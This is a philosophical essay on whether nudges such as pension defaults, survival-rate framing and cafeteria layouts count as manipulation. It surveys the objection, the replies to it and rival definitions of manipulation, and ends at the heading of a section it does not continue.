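# Is nudging manipulation? The objection, its defenses, and the test posed by persuasive language models

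## What is a nudge, and why is it accused of manipulation?

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or changing incentives much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the word into public policy with their book *Nudge* (2008), where they urged governments, employers and other institutions to use nudges to help people save more, eat better and look after their health. Bovens noted in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008) that the two had already advised Barack Obama and that David Cameron's camp in Britain had welcomed them.

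Critics replied that many nudges manipulate people. They argue that a nudge often works because human judgment has predictable weaknesses, and that using those weaknesses to steer people does not persuade them of anything. The dispute matters for any attempt to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and writers have begun to extend it to artificial intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018; current text 2026) reports that in 2025 Sunstein proposed a right against manipulation and worked out its consequences for nudges, AI and deepfakes.

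### The definition

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as something that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way" without removing any options or much changing economic incentives (quoted in Parmer, 2023, *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*). A ban on junk food is therefore not a nudge, and neither is a heavy tax on it. Sunstein also requires that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid". A review in The New York Review of Books quotes this condition along with his example of placing fruit at eye level in a school cafeteria.

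A nudger changes the choice architecture, which is the order and wording of the options, the defaults, and the surroundings in which a person chooses. A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Every choice has some architecture, whether or not anyone designed it.

The definition does not restrict nudging to governments or to good ends. In a 2014 discussion of Sunstein's later book *Why Nudge?* in The New York Review of Books, the legal and political philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out that salesmen and retailers nudge customers all the time for their own profit. The definition also leaves out psychology, but elsewhere in the book Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges are meant to move "Humans", while "Econs", the perfectly rational agents of economic theory, would ignore them (Congiu and Moscati 2022, *A Review of Nudges*). If a perfectly rational person would ignore an influence,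 it is natural to suspect that it works on something other than reason.

Some philosophers build this suspicion into the definition of a nudge. Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys, for instance, define nudges as influences that tap "a-rational" psychological mechanisms. Parmer objects that such definitions prejudge the ethical debate, because the rationality of those mechanisms is itself in dispute. He seems right. The broader definition leaves the question open and also includes nudges, such as a clear label, that nobody would think of as tricks.

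### Three nudges

Many American employees never join their workplace retirement plan, even though contributions are tax-deferred and the employer contributes too. Waldron, following Thaler and Sunstein, attributes this mostly to inertia. Seminars on retirement planning do not help much, because employees leave them eager to save and then fail to follow through. Automatic enrolment makes membership the default, so inertia keeps employees in the plan. The employer signs everybody up at a set contribution, and anyone who would rather keep the money can leave.

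Another kind of nudge works through wording. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than when she says that 10% die. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same facts in different but equivalent words. In Parmer's throat cancer variant, the surgeon fears that her patient will give too much weight to the hardships of recovery, such as a long period on a feeding tube. She tells him about all of these hardships and only chooses the more encouraging way to state the success rate, so she can nudge him while fully informing him.

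The remaining example is the cafeteria, where the manager puts the healthier food at eye level or early in the line because people tend to take what they see first. The cake is still there at the same price. Parmer imagines a technology firm whose "Wellness Guru" lights the fruit bowls at the entrance and puts the cookies below waist height at the end of the counter. The firm does this partly in the hope that healthier employees will work harder, so a nudge can benefit the nudger and the chooser in different ways.

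These cases work in different ways. A default takes effect when a person does nothing. A frame affects a patient while he is listening and weighing what he hears. The placement of food affects what people notice, often before they have begun to weigh their options.

### Fast and slow thinking

The psychology behind nudging is based on a distinction between two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, as in recognizing that a voice is angry. System 2 is slow and deliberate, as in working through a tax return. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the distinction famous in 2011, and *From Nudging to Budging* traces the labels to Keith Stanovich and Richard West in 2000. Many writers prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes, which avoid suggesting that the two are separate parts of the brain.

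Fast thinking relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb. Waldron gives "Always order the special" and "Vote the party line" as examples. Parmer discusses two that fit the nudges above. A person who satisfices takes the first option that is good enough, which may be why more people choose the apple when it is at the front of the counter and the chocolate cake is at the back. A person who follows the status quo heuristic does nothing when she lacks the information to choose well, which may be why defaults stick. These rules save time and often work well enough. A bias is the systematic error that results when people apply a rule in a situation it does not suit. For example, an employee who signs nothing because she cannot tell one pension fund from another is following a rule that would do her no harm in many other settings.

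Waldron describes nudging as a sort of equation in which a given choice architecture plus a heuristic yields a particular outcome. A planner who cannot change the heuristic can change the architecture until the right outcome appears. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) describes this procedure as odd because nudges that aim to correct flawed deliberation rely on the same mechanisms that made it flawed.

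However, the word "automatic" does not explain how a Type 1 process works or show whether it responds well or badly to reasons. These processes are fast, effortless and typically unconscious, but those features, which Parmer calls symptoms, describe only how the processes look from outside.

### The objection in four premises

*Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* describes the charge of manipulation as a persistent and central criticism of nudging. Critics word the charge differently, but most versions follow this pattern.

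1. Many nudges work through biases.
2. What works through biases goes around the person's deliberation.
3. Going around someone's deliberation in order to steer them is manipulative.
4. Manipulation wrongs its target even when it helps.

It follows that many nudges wrong the people they steer, including those who end up healthier or richer. This does not apply to every nudge, because some plainly do not depend on bias. If a government makes credit card companies state their fees and interest clearly, customers may borrow less simply because they now know what borrowing costs.

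The third premise has support even from a co-inventor of the nudge. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein calls an action manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This is close to the critics' standard, although much depends on what counts as "sufficiently". He also objects that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and that it may leave them worse off, since the choice may serve the manipulator. Only the objections from autonomy and dignity can support the fourth premise as it stands, because that premise is about people whom the manipulation helps.

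"Wrongs" is ambiguous too. It can mean a pro tanto wrong, which is wrong to some extent but may be outweighed by other considerations. On this reading, the objection shows that a nudger needs a justification. To show that nobody should nudge, a critic would also have to argue that the benefits never outweigh the wrong.

### Early versions of the charge

Bovens took the cafeteria and a scheme called Save More Tomorrow as typical cases. In Save More Tomorrow, employees agree well ahead of time to put next year's raise into their pension. They accept this much more readily than the same deduction once the raise has arrived, because people dislike parting with what they already have (the endowment effect) and find it easier to be strong-willed about the future than about today. Bovens observes that such mechanisms "work better in the dark". If the employer explains the endowment effect, fewer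 employees may sign up. In another of his examples, the buyer of a new car will often add an expensive radio on the day of purchase, though he would never spend that sum on the same radio a day later. Once somebody points this out, he tries to be more consistent.

Bovens concludes that a person who acts under such an influence is not fully autonomous. A dish's position at the front of the line causes people to choose it but gives them no reason to prefer it. He applies this even to people who nudge themselves. A dieter makes an autonomous decision when he rearranges his fridge, but not when he later reaches for the carrot at the front. Bovens also claims that these nudges become less effective the more openly the nudger discloses each one, but he cites no trial in which a nudger did so.

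Bovens does not condemn nudging, however. He compares it with an imaginary anti-obesity campaign in which a government inserts subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. The government could announce that it uses such pictures, just as it could announce that it nudges, and Bovens calls this type transparency. He also requires token transparency, which means that a watchful person must be able, at least in principle, to detect each particular use. No viewer can detect a subliminal image without special equipment, but a diner can see where the fruit is, and an employee can read the enrolment form. The surgeon would arguably pass as well, since a patient who hears that 90% survive can work out that 10% die, though a frightened patient may not.

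Bovens also considers whose preferences a nudge serves. An employee who wants to save but keeps putting off the paperwork has less reason to object to a nudge toward saving than one who has thought about it and sees no need to save. He worries that constant steering could infantilise people, so that they stop taking responsibility for their own welfare. He leaves this as an empirical question, which is hard to answer because a population's weak sense of responsibility might lead to paternalistic policies rather than result from them.

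In a 2010 essay quoted at length in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch put more emphasis on the relation between the nudger and the nudged. They separate freedom, the alternatives open to a person, from autonomy, her control over her own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan adds an alternative, while one who sets a default to exploit employees' inertia leaves the alternatives unchanged and takes over part of the deciding. Hausman and Welch call an organised government effort of this second sort "disrespectful social control". They conclude that shaping people's choices can be more insidious than open constraint. A driver who buckles her seat belt to avoid a fine still makes up her own mind, but a viewer who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message does not.

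The argument relies heavily on the toothbrushing case, which is hypothetical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the popular picture of subliminal advertising wildly exaggerated, and an employee can notice a pension default and leave the plan, so the comparison is a stronger objection to secret influence than to automatic enrolment. Hausman and Welch also make an argument that doesn't depend on this case. They grant that a would-be persuader may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority. But they argue that someone who offers facts and valid arguments is trying to leave the judgment to the listener, while someone who exploits inattention is trying to replace it with his own. They therefore exempt measures that push nobody in a particular direction, such as a cooling-off period after a purchase.

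Intention matters even more to Martin Wilkinson, a political theorist at the University of Auckland who published *Nudging and Manipulation* in 2013. In a short post for a London School of Economics blog, he says a manipulator wants to control someone's beliefs or actions in an underhand way, so manipulation depends on both the method and the aim. The method alone is not enough. For example, his water bill in New Zealand shows the average consumption of families of various sizes. Some customers may cut back to conform, but when Wilkinson saw that he used more than average, he looked for a leak and fixed it. On his account, an employer who enrols everyone in a savings plan by default, and is content for people with good reasons to leave, does not manipulate them, but an employer does if they are determined to raise savings and use a manipulative method to do it. This view is plausible, but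 it makes the charge hard to check, because two employers with different aims can hand out identical forms.

Waldron's complaint is about dignity, by which he means a person's awareness of her own worth as a chooser. He objects that a nudge leaves her bad rule of thumb in place and rearranges the world so that the rule gives a better answer, much as one indulges a child, instead of teaching her to drop it. Waldron admits that the nudger is not exactly using her as a mere means, since she benefits. "Still," he writes, "my choosing is being made a mere means to my ends by somebody else." This reminds him of what the philosopher Bernard Williams called Government House utilitarianism, in which an elite knows the moral truth and hands simple rules to the natives.

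Waldron uses drunk-driving statistics to show that someone can say only true things and still fail to take another person's capacity for thought seriously. American drivers report about 112 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year, and crashes involving such drivers killed 10,228 people in 2010, roughly one death for every 11,000 episodes. Lawmakers prefer to say that alcohol is responsible for nearly a third of traffic deaths. That figure is true and discourages drunk driving, but it gives a driver almost no idea of how dangerous a particular trip would be. Waldron does not attribute this practice to Sunstein.

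Waldron's conclusion is milder than his argument suggests. He finds Sunstein's nudges sensible individually, but he is troubled by a world in which officials and marketers shape nearly every choice. Even so, Joseph Heath, in *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism* on In Due Course, called Waldron's position a precise statement of the view that people need to abandon, an older Enlightenment ideal that Heath labels "Enlightenment 1.0".

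These critics would disagree about an employee who would once have stayed out of the pension plan through inertia alone and who now stays in for the same reason. On Bovens's account of autonomy, her old situation seems no more her own doing than her new one. Hausman and Welch see a difference, because the new default imposes someone else's will on her. Waldron also sees a difference, because somebody has noticed her thoughtlessness and decided to use it.

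Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, doubts that any of this makes non-rational influence objectionable in itself, since non-rational processes always condition human reasoning. He recasts the worry as political. Visitors to a hospital with attractive, prominent stairs may never realise that the design reflects a policy about exercise, and people who do not notice a policy are unlikely to organise against it. But he does not think that every default needs close democratic control, and he ends by looking for the particular decisions that people must make for themselves. His concern is somewhat different from the charge of manipulation, because a nudge could satisfy everyone's wish for democratic oversight and still manipulate the person it influences.

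### Identifying manipulation and judging it

Much confusion in this debate comes from treating two questions as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). The first three premises of the objection concern identification, and the fourth concerns evaluation. Two doctors could agree that the surgeon manipulates her patient when she says "90% survive" but disagree about whether she should stop.

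Wilkinson separates whether a nudge is manipulative from whether it is justified. Lines painted on a road can make drivers feel they are going faster than they are, so they slow down and crash less. He writes that if this is manipulation, it is a tiny amount, and the lives saved seem to him to justify it.

The questions do constrain each other, though. Suppose a critic counts every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion (offering reasons and evidence for the other person to assess) as manipulation. If she also holds that manipulation is always impermissible, she must condemn dressing up for a job interview. Ordinary language adds a further difficulty, because "manipulative" is usually a term of blame. Someone who builds that blame into the definition needs no separate argument for the fourth premise, but will find it harder to show that a cafeteria layout is manipulative. Bovens,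 by contrast, describes all nudges as a manipulation of choices through choice architecture, but approves of some of them.

### Which premise the defenders reject

A defender of a particular nudge needs to defeat only one premise, and the main defenses aim at different ones.

Some defenders argue that educative nudges, such as labels, reminders and warnings that inform people or prompt reflection, do not work through biases. Another defense applies the same reasoning to frames and defaults. A surgeon's choice of words may reveal what she thinks of the operation, and a default may look like advice, so a patient or an employee who responds to either could be drawing a sensible inference. The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the second premise, that such influences bypass deliberation. He argues that the fast processes on which nudges act are themselves reasoning mechanisms.

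Others accept this psychology but deny that it makes nudges manipulative. They argue that something must stand at eye level, so a manager isn't manipulating anyone by choosing what goes there. The remaining defenders concede that some nudges manipulate, but argue that manipulation doesn't wrong people if they agreed to it or if the benefit is large enough. Wilkinson, who worked for eight years before joining a pension scheme, says he would have been glad to be enrolled automatically.

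## What makes an influence manipulative?

The objection to nudging depends on its third premise, that steering someone by bypassing their deliberation is manipulative. This premise suggests a partial definition of manipulation, and philosophers have proposed about a dozen rivals. They test each definition on examples to see whether it is too narrow, leaving out plainly manipulative influences, or too broad, including influences nobody would complain about.

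The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, written by Robert Noggle, who also proposed two of the rival accounts, gives several such examples. Irving has tried giving Tonya reasons to do what he wants, but she still plans to do something else. He might now charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgment, or let her see that he will sulk if she refuses. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation. Some of them deceive Tonya and others only wear her down, and much of the disagreement about what makes an influence manipulative comes from this difference.

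Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, uses a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow to distinguish psychological from situational manipulation. A psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man called Smith, so he climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police take him for a suicide risk and bring him back, and this time the clinic admits him. Smith manipulates the police psychologically, by influencing what they think, and the clinic situationally, by leaving it no real alternative. A nudge leaves options and incentives nearly as they were, so it cannot manipulate anyone in the second way. If the cafeteria manager manipulates her customers by moving the fruit, she does it psychologically, even though she changes only their surroundings.

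### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

Subliminal advertising is the best case for the view that manipulation bypasses reason, but little other manipulation works the same way. If a message too brief to notice could make cinema-goers buy a Coke, it would influence them without any input from their deliberation, and most people would readily call it manipulation. By contrast, Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a guilt trip. Janice has booked a trip to Brazil, and her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money. All weekend he tells her that the country is dangerous and that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike has manipulated her, but he has hardly bypassed her deliberation, since she has probably spent most of the weekend thinking about the trip.

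Another definition counts any non-rational influence on someone's deliberation as manipulation. This covers the guilt trip, and it fits the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But it also covers graphic pictures that tell a smoker nothing new about the dangers of smoking, and appeals to the Golden Rule that ask someone to imagine being on the receiving end, which few people would call manipulative. One could reply that fear is a rational response to lung cancer, and that an appeal to emotion counts as reasoning when the emotion is appropriate. The definition then needs a test for which emotional appeals are appropriate, and finding one is nearly the same problem as deciding which influences are manipulative.

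A critic of nudging can easily switch between these two readings. Bypassing reason in the strict sense is clearly manipulative, but few nudges do it, perhaps only a default that applies to an employee who never opens the envelope. Most nudges bypass reason in the loose sense, but so do the pictures of a smoker's lungs.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that a person is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects and other biases, because Type 1 processes operate without the person's awareness. It also gives a simple way to distinguish manipulation from arguments and threats, which both work openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, accepts that the view has these advantages but argues that it is false.

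Nagging is the plainest counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and Mike need not hide anything either. As Barnhill points out, Janice may be fully aware of what he is doing and still cancel her trip. Klenk adds a case by the philosopher Moti Gorin in which two colleagues compete for a promotion and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret of his reasons. In a bad week she relapses and loses the promotion. Some writers respond that manipulators must hide their intention, even if they don't hide the influence itself. Manipulators do often conceal what they are after, as Iago does in Shakespeare's *Othello*, but the teenager's parents know exactly what the teenager wants.

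Klenk gives another argument, which does not depend on anyone's reaction to these cases. Suppose a car salesman invites a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the more expensive model. On the hidden-influence view, the salesman has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer notices the tactic, so whether manipulation occurred depends on how alert the buyer was. Klenk thinks this wrongly places responsibility on the buyer, and that it would encourage governments to educate the public when they ought to restrain the manipulators.

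This argument seems weaker than the examples. "Manipulate" may be a success word, as Barnhill holds. In that case the salesman tried to manipulate and failed, much as a liar whom nobody believes fails to deceive. The person who sees exactly what is happening and gives in anyway is still a problem for the hidden-influence view.

### Tricking someone into a mistake

Another family of accounts describes manipulation as trickery that leaves its victim with a faulty mental state. Its model is Iago, who leads Othello into a false belief, groundless suspicion and a murderous rage. Noggle wrote in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulative action is an attempt to make someone fall short of them. Ideally, a person believes what is true and relevant, wants what he thinks he has most reason to want, and feels what suits the situation. He should also attend to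 what matters for the choice he faces. The relevant ideals are the ones the influencer thinks apply to the other person.

Noggle's account explains why some emotional appeals are not manipulative. A speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that her listener feels as sad as she thinks the facts deserve, uses a non-rational method. But she is trying to move him toward the ideal, and Noggle calls this counselling. The account also distinguishes the guilt trip from another conversation that Barnhill imagines, in which Janice has embezzled money and Mike keeps telling her that what she did was wrong. Both conversations make Janice feel guilty, but Mike thinks that much guilt is warranted only in the embezzlement case.

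Barnhill considers Noggle's account nearly right but too broad, and she narrows it case by case. Secretly giving someone a drug that makes her agreeable does not seem to be manipulation, so Barnhill requires that manipulation act directly on beliefs, desires or emotions. She also excludes lying and plain intimidation, which have their own names, but admits that this may look ad hoc.

Self-interest is a harder case for her. In an invented conversation, a political adviser tells President George W. Bush that looking tough, for example by invading Iraq, will help him win re-election, and Bush acts on it. Bush is much too self-interested, yet the adviser has only given him information and advice. Still, manipulation can serve the target's interests, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine.

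Barnhill's definition therefore requires that the person fall short of the ideals in ways that typically aren't in their self-interest, or are unlikely to be in the present context. In other words, the manipulator makes someone give in to a weakness. Barnhill published a version of this definition in 2014.

One of her pairs of cases resembles the cafeteria case. A homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house to make buyers like the place manipulates them, but a baker who sets fresh cookies in an open window does not manipulate passersby. The smell is a bad reason to buy a house but an acceptable reason to buy a cookie. The case of a diner who takes an apple because he sees it first falls between these two. He learns nothing about the apple from its position, but little depends on his choice of snack.

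In Claudia Mills's 1995 account, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. An advertisement that sells cigarettes by showing a vigorous cowboy fits this well. Barnhill objects that the account does not cover the cookies in the house, because the owner does not present their smell as a reason for anything. Many nudges, such as a default or the arrangement of a shelf, also make no argument, so they don't count as manipulation on Mills's account, though perhaps only because the account is too narrow.

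Writers in this family disagree about how to judge what is faulty. Mills and Noggle, in his 1996 paper, go by what the influencer regards as faulty, while the philosopher Jason Hanna goes by what is actually faulty. Suppose the surgeon wrongly believes that her patient exaggerates the hardships of recovery, and her "90% survive" makes him too hopeful. She has manipulated him by Hanna's standard but not by Noggle's.

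Manipulation may not require an actual fault. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, imagines that Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is then true, but he can still complain about how Iago led him to it. Noggle's 1996 version handles this case better than Hanna's, since Iago was at least trying to mislead Othello.

Noggle applies the trickery view to nudges in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018). He considers nudges that make an option or a fact more salient, or noticeable, without adding information. Such a nudge is manipulative if it makes something stand out more than its relevance to the decision warrants, but not if it merely highlights a true and important fact.

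This is the most usable test these accounts provide for the cafeteria, but it requires some measure of how much attention an apple deserves. Health may matter more than anything else about lunch to a diner with diabetes, and hardly at all to someone eating out on his birthday. Both walk past the same display, so on this test a single arrangement can manipulate one customer and inform another.

### Pressure

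Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail do not obviously involve trickery. The target may believe nothing false and simply find it unpleasant to refuse. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear she will be upset if her patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it, but he feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her, so he agrees. The doctor has not persuaded him, and she has not coerced him either, because he could refuse without overwhelming difficulty. Faden, Beauchamp and King call such in-between cases manipulation.

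In *Between Reason and Coercion*, Blumenthal-Barby (2012) describes this three-way division as the predominant one in bioethics, with manipulation covering everything between rational persuasion and coercion. Defining manipulation solely as pressure would leave out cases like Iago's, since he manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most writers who discuss manipulative pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

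Sunstein requires that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid, so a nudge can exert little pressure. *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* therefore finds that salience nudges do not seem manipulative on the pressure view. The result changes under a definition that Barnhill takes from Faden and Beauchamp, which says that psychological manipulation works by changing mental processes other than those involved in understanding. The cafeteria manager manipulates her customers on this definition, but anyone who asks for a date in a charming way also manipulates the person they ask, so Barnhill rejects it.

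Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation, as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, covers both Iago and the nagging teenager. But it does not explain why the two kinds of influence belong together. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion. That would explain the connection, but adolescents who openly press a friend to smoke are not deceiving anyone.

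### What the influencer cares about

Other philosophers look for the common element in the manipulator's attitude to reasons. Gorin describes manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and says it need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. His story of the two colleagues shows the appeal of this view. The man who tempts the recovering alcoholic may say nothing false and hide nothing, but his methods don't depend on whether she has any reason to drink.

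The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many notions of a reason, including moral, prudential, subjective and objective ones, and that the account is hard to assess until someone says which of them a manipulator fails to track. The account also has difficulty with an applicant who wears a good suit to a job interview. He knows the suit gives the employer very little evidence about what he is like on other days, but it would be odd to call him a manipulator.

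Klenk thinks manipulators are careless about revealing reasons. On his definition, someone aims to manipulate another person if and only if (a) he wants her to do, think or feel something through some method, and (b) he disregards whether that method reveals to her whatever reasons she may have to do, think or feel it. He chooses the method because it works, and would have chosen it even if it revealed no reasons to her. He may still care a great deal about whether she has such reasons. Klenk's 2022 chapter compares manipulation with bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who cares enough about the truth to steer people away from it.

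This account covers nagging and guilt trips as well as Iago's scheming. It requires no ill will, so it appeals to people who want to call software manipulative. It also bears on nudging, because Klenk names paternalist choice architects among his examples of manipulators, next to parents of small children. Both groups may act for good reasons, but they choose a method for its effect without trying to increase anyone's insight.

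Sunstein's standard, under which an influence is manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage reflection and deliberation, often gives the same result. Klenk rejects it because people have good reasons for many unreflective thoughts and feelings, and an influence can reveal those reasons without prompting deliberation. But his own definition may be too broad. Barnhill's baker puts the cookies in the window because the smell brings people in, and he may never have considered whether it reveals a reason to buy them. Klenk would have to call the baker a manipulator or show that the baker cares more about his customers' reasons than he seems to.

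Most of these accounts assume that the influencer knows roughly what he is doing. Kate Manne has questioned even that. In her example, a woman named Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The gifts seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan has no conscious intention of doing so. If Joan manipulates her relatives, a manager could manipulate diners with a layout that she sincerely thinks is just tidy.

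The political theorist Keith Dowding starts with persuasion and treats manipulation as what falls outside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy forbid speakers to appeal to reasons they do not accept or emotions they do not share. These conditions rule out a politician stirring up a fear he does not feel. They also seem to rule out an atheist reminding a Christian friend of the Sermon on the Mount, which does not seem manipulative if the atheist is open about his own views.

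The surgeon meets Dowding's conditions if she herself regards a 90% survival rate as a reason to operate. The conditions are harder to apply to the employer, who states no reason. We would have to ask how she would explain the pre-filled form to an employee who asked about it, and whether she would believe her own explanation.

### Three accounts from 2025

Massimo Renzo rejects the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. In his view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, in order to make her fall short. She may fall short by not doing what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The manipulator does not switch off her ability to respond to reasons, because his plan depends on it. Iago's handkerchief would have been useless against a man who could not draw conclusions from evidence. (For Renzo this also explains what is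 wrong with manipulation, since the victim's own agency becomes a tool for someone else's ends.)

This account deals well with intelligent victims but less well with subliminal messages, the case that first made the bypassing view attractive. A subliminal message that caused people to buy a Coke without any thought would make no use of their reasoning, so Renzo seems unable to call it manipulation. He could answer that real subliminal messages have no such power.

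Renzo's view blocks a quick defense of nudges, which is that people who respond to defaults and layouts are reasoning, perhaps even reasoning well. Parmer thinks that many of the heuristics involved are good rules to reason with, but raises a separate worry that the designer of a nudge can rely on people to guide themselves sensibly toward the designer's own ends. For example, an employee who stays in the pension plan because she assumes that somebody competent chose it has made a reasonable inference, but an employer who knows this could use the same inference to sell her an expensive fund.

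Noggle's mistake account, also from 2025, extends his older view to cover pressure. He now argues that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while in pressure it is akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgment. A father makes this second kind of mistake if he knows his daughter should not have a new phone but buys it because he can no longer stand the nagging.

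This is the neatest account so far of what Iago and the teenager have in common. Its weak point is the claim about akrasia, which Shlomo Cohen has disputed. Another father may calmly decide that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone. He makes no mistake, yet his daughter has used the same tactic that the first father faced.

In a 2025 book, Cohen gives up the search for a definition. He calls manipulation a cluster concept, meaning that cases belong to it by how closely they resemble clear examples. Felicia Ackerman argued for a similar view in 1995, and Barnhill jokes that she will fall back on it when readers send her seventeen counterexamples.

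Cohen adds that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. The features that make this metaphor apt include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency, unwanted effects, and departure from what people expect in the situation. No single set of these features is necessary and sufficient, and most come in degrees, which explains why people argue endlessly about borderline cases. A drawback is that Cohen also counts many harmless ways of easing social situations as manipulation, such as using non-rational means to calm a nervous guest.

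### The verdicts on three nudges

Most of the following verdicts on the employer, the surgeon and the cafeteria manager are inferences from the wording of each definition, since few of the philosophers have judged these particular cases. The verdicts are based on the assumption that all three are trying to help the people they nudge.

| Account | Pension default | "90% survive" | Fruit at eye level |
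|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, on the strict reading | Perhaps: it works on people who never think about it | No: the patient weighs what he hears | Perhaps: a diner may take the apple before thinking |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Unclear: the default is in plain view, but its pull is not | Probably: few patients notice that the wording sways them | Unclear: the fruit is visible, but the reason for its place is not |
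| Trickery (Noggle in 1996) | No: the employer aims at no faulty belief, desire or emotion | No: she aims at a truer estimate | No, if the manager thinks fruit deserves the attention |
| Playing on a weakness (Barnhill) | Yes, if inertia is a weakness | No, if the patient ends up judging better | Yes, if taking what comes first is a weakness |
| Disguised bad reasons (Mills) | No: the form offers no reason, good or bad | No: a high survival rate is a real reason | No: the counter offers no reason |
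| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No: leaving takes only a form | No, unless she shows displeasure as well | No: the cake costs no more than before |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes: inertia would keep people in a bad plan too | Yes: the wording would flatter a bad operation too | Yes: the same spot would sell cake |
| Carelessness about revealing reasons (Klenk) | Yes: the employer picks the default because it works | Yes, if she would use the words even if they revealed nothing | Yes: the manager picks the spot because it works |
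| Reasons the speaker accepts (Dowding) | Unclear: the employer states no reason | No: she accepts the survival rate as a reason | Unclear: the manager states no reason |
| Turning reasoning against itself (Renzo) | Only if she means people to join for a bad reason | Only if she wants him to decide badly | Only if the manager wants a poor choice, or a poor reason for it |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle in 2025) | Only for staff who would do better not to save | Only if he becomes too hopeful | Only if the fruit gets undue attention |
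| Cluster concept (Cohen) | Slightly: it exploits inertia, but openly | More so: a frightened patient expects neutral facts | Slightly: it exploits habit, with little at stake |

Given the same facts, the pressure account implies that none of the three manipulates anyone, while Klenk's account implies that all three probably do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, and the disagreement between these accounts suggests why more psychological research would not settle the matter. Two philosophers could agree on exactly how a default affects an employee and still disagree about whether her employer manipulates her.

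The verdicts from Gorin's test are the least certain, because they depend on what counts as the "process of influence." If the process is just the mechanism, all three nudges fail, since inertia and position don't respond to reasons. But if it includes the nudger, all three may pass, since she would change the default if the plan were bad and reword her advice if the operation were dangerous.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a good result can show that a doubtful method was not manipulative. The surgeon can defend herself to Noggle by showing that her patient ended up with a more accurate view of the operation. That would not satisfy Klenk, because it does not show that she chose her words to let the patient see his reasons. A defender of nudges therefore has to know which account the critic holds before deciding what evidence would help.

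The accounts that most readily count nudges as manipulation also do the least to show that nudging is wrong. Klenk treats "manipulation" as a morally neutral term and suspects that careless influence is often permissible. Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad. Noggle thinks manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, but on his account a well-meaning employer rarely manipulates anyone. The original objection needs both its third premise, about what counts as manipulation, and its fourth, about whether manipulation is wrong. An account broad enough to make the third plausible for ordinary nudges tends to weaken the fourth.

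Some philosophers would rather set the definition aside. Sophie Gibert, who argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, doubts that we need to define it to answer the moral questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill similarly argued in 2022 that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that provokes the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. With the pension default, the feature is its reliance on inertia. With the surgeon, it is a choice of words that a frightened patient may not notice. The cafeteria manager's critics object that she chose the fruit's position deliberately, although she had to put something there.

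## If every choice must be arranged somehow, can arranging it be manipulative?

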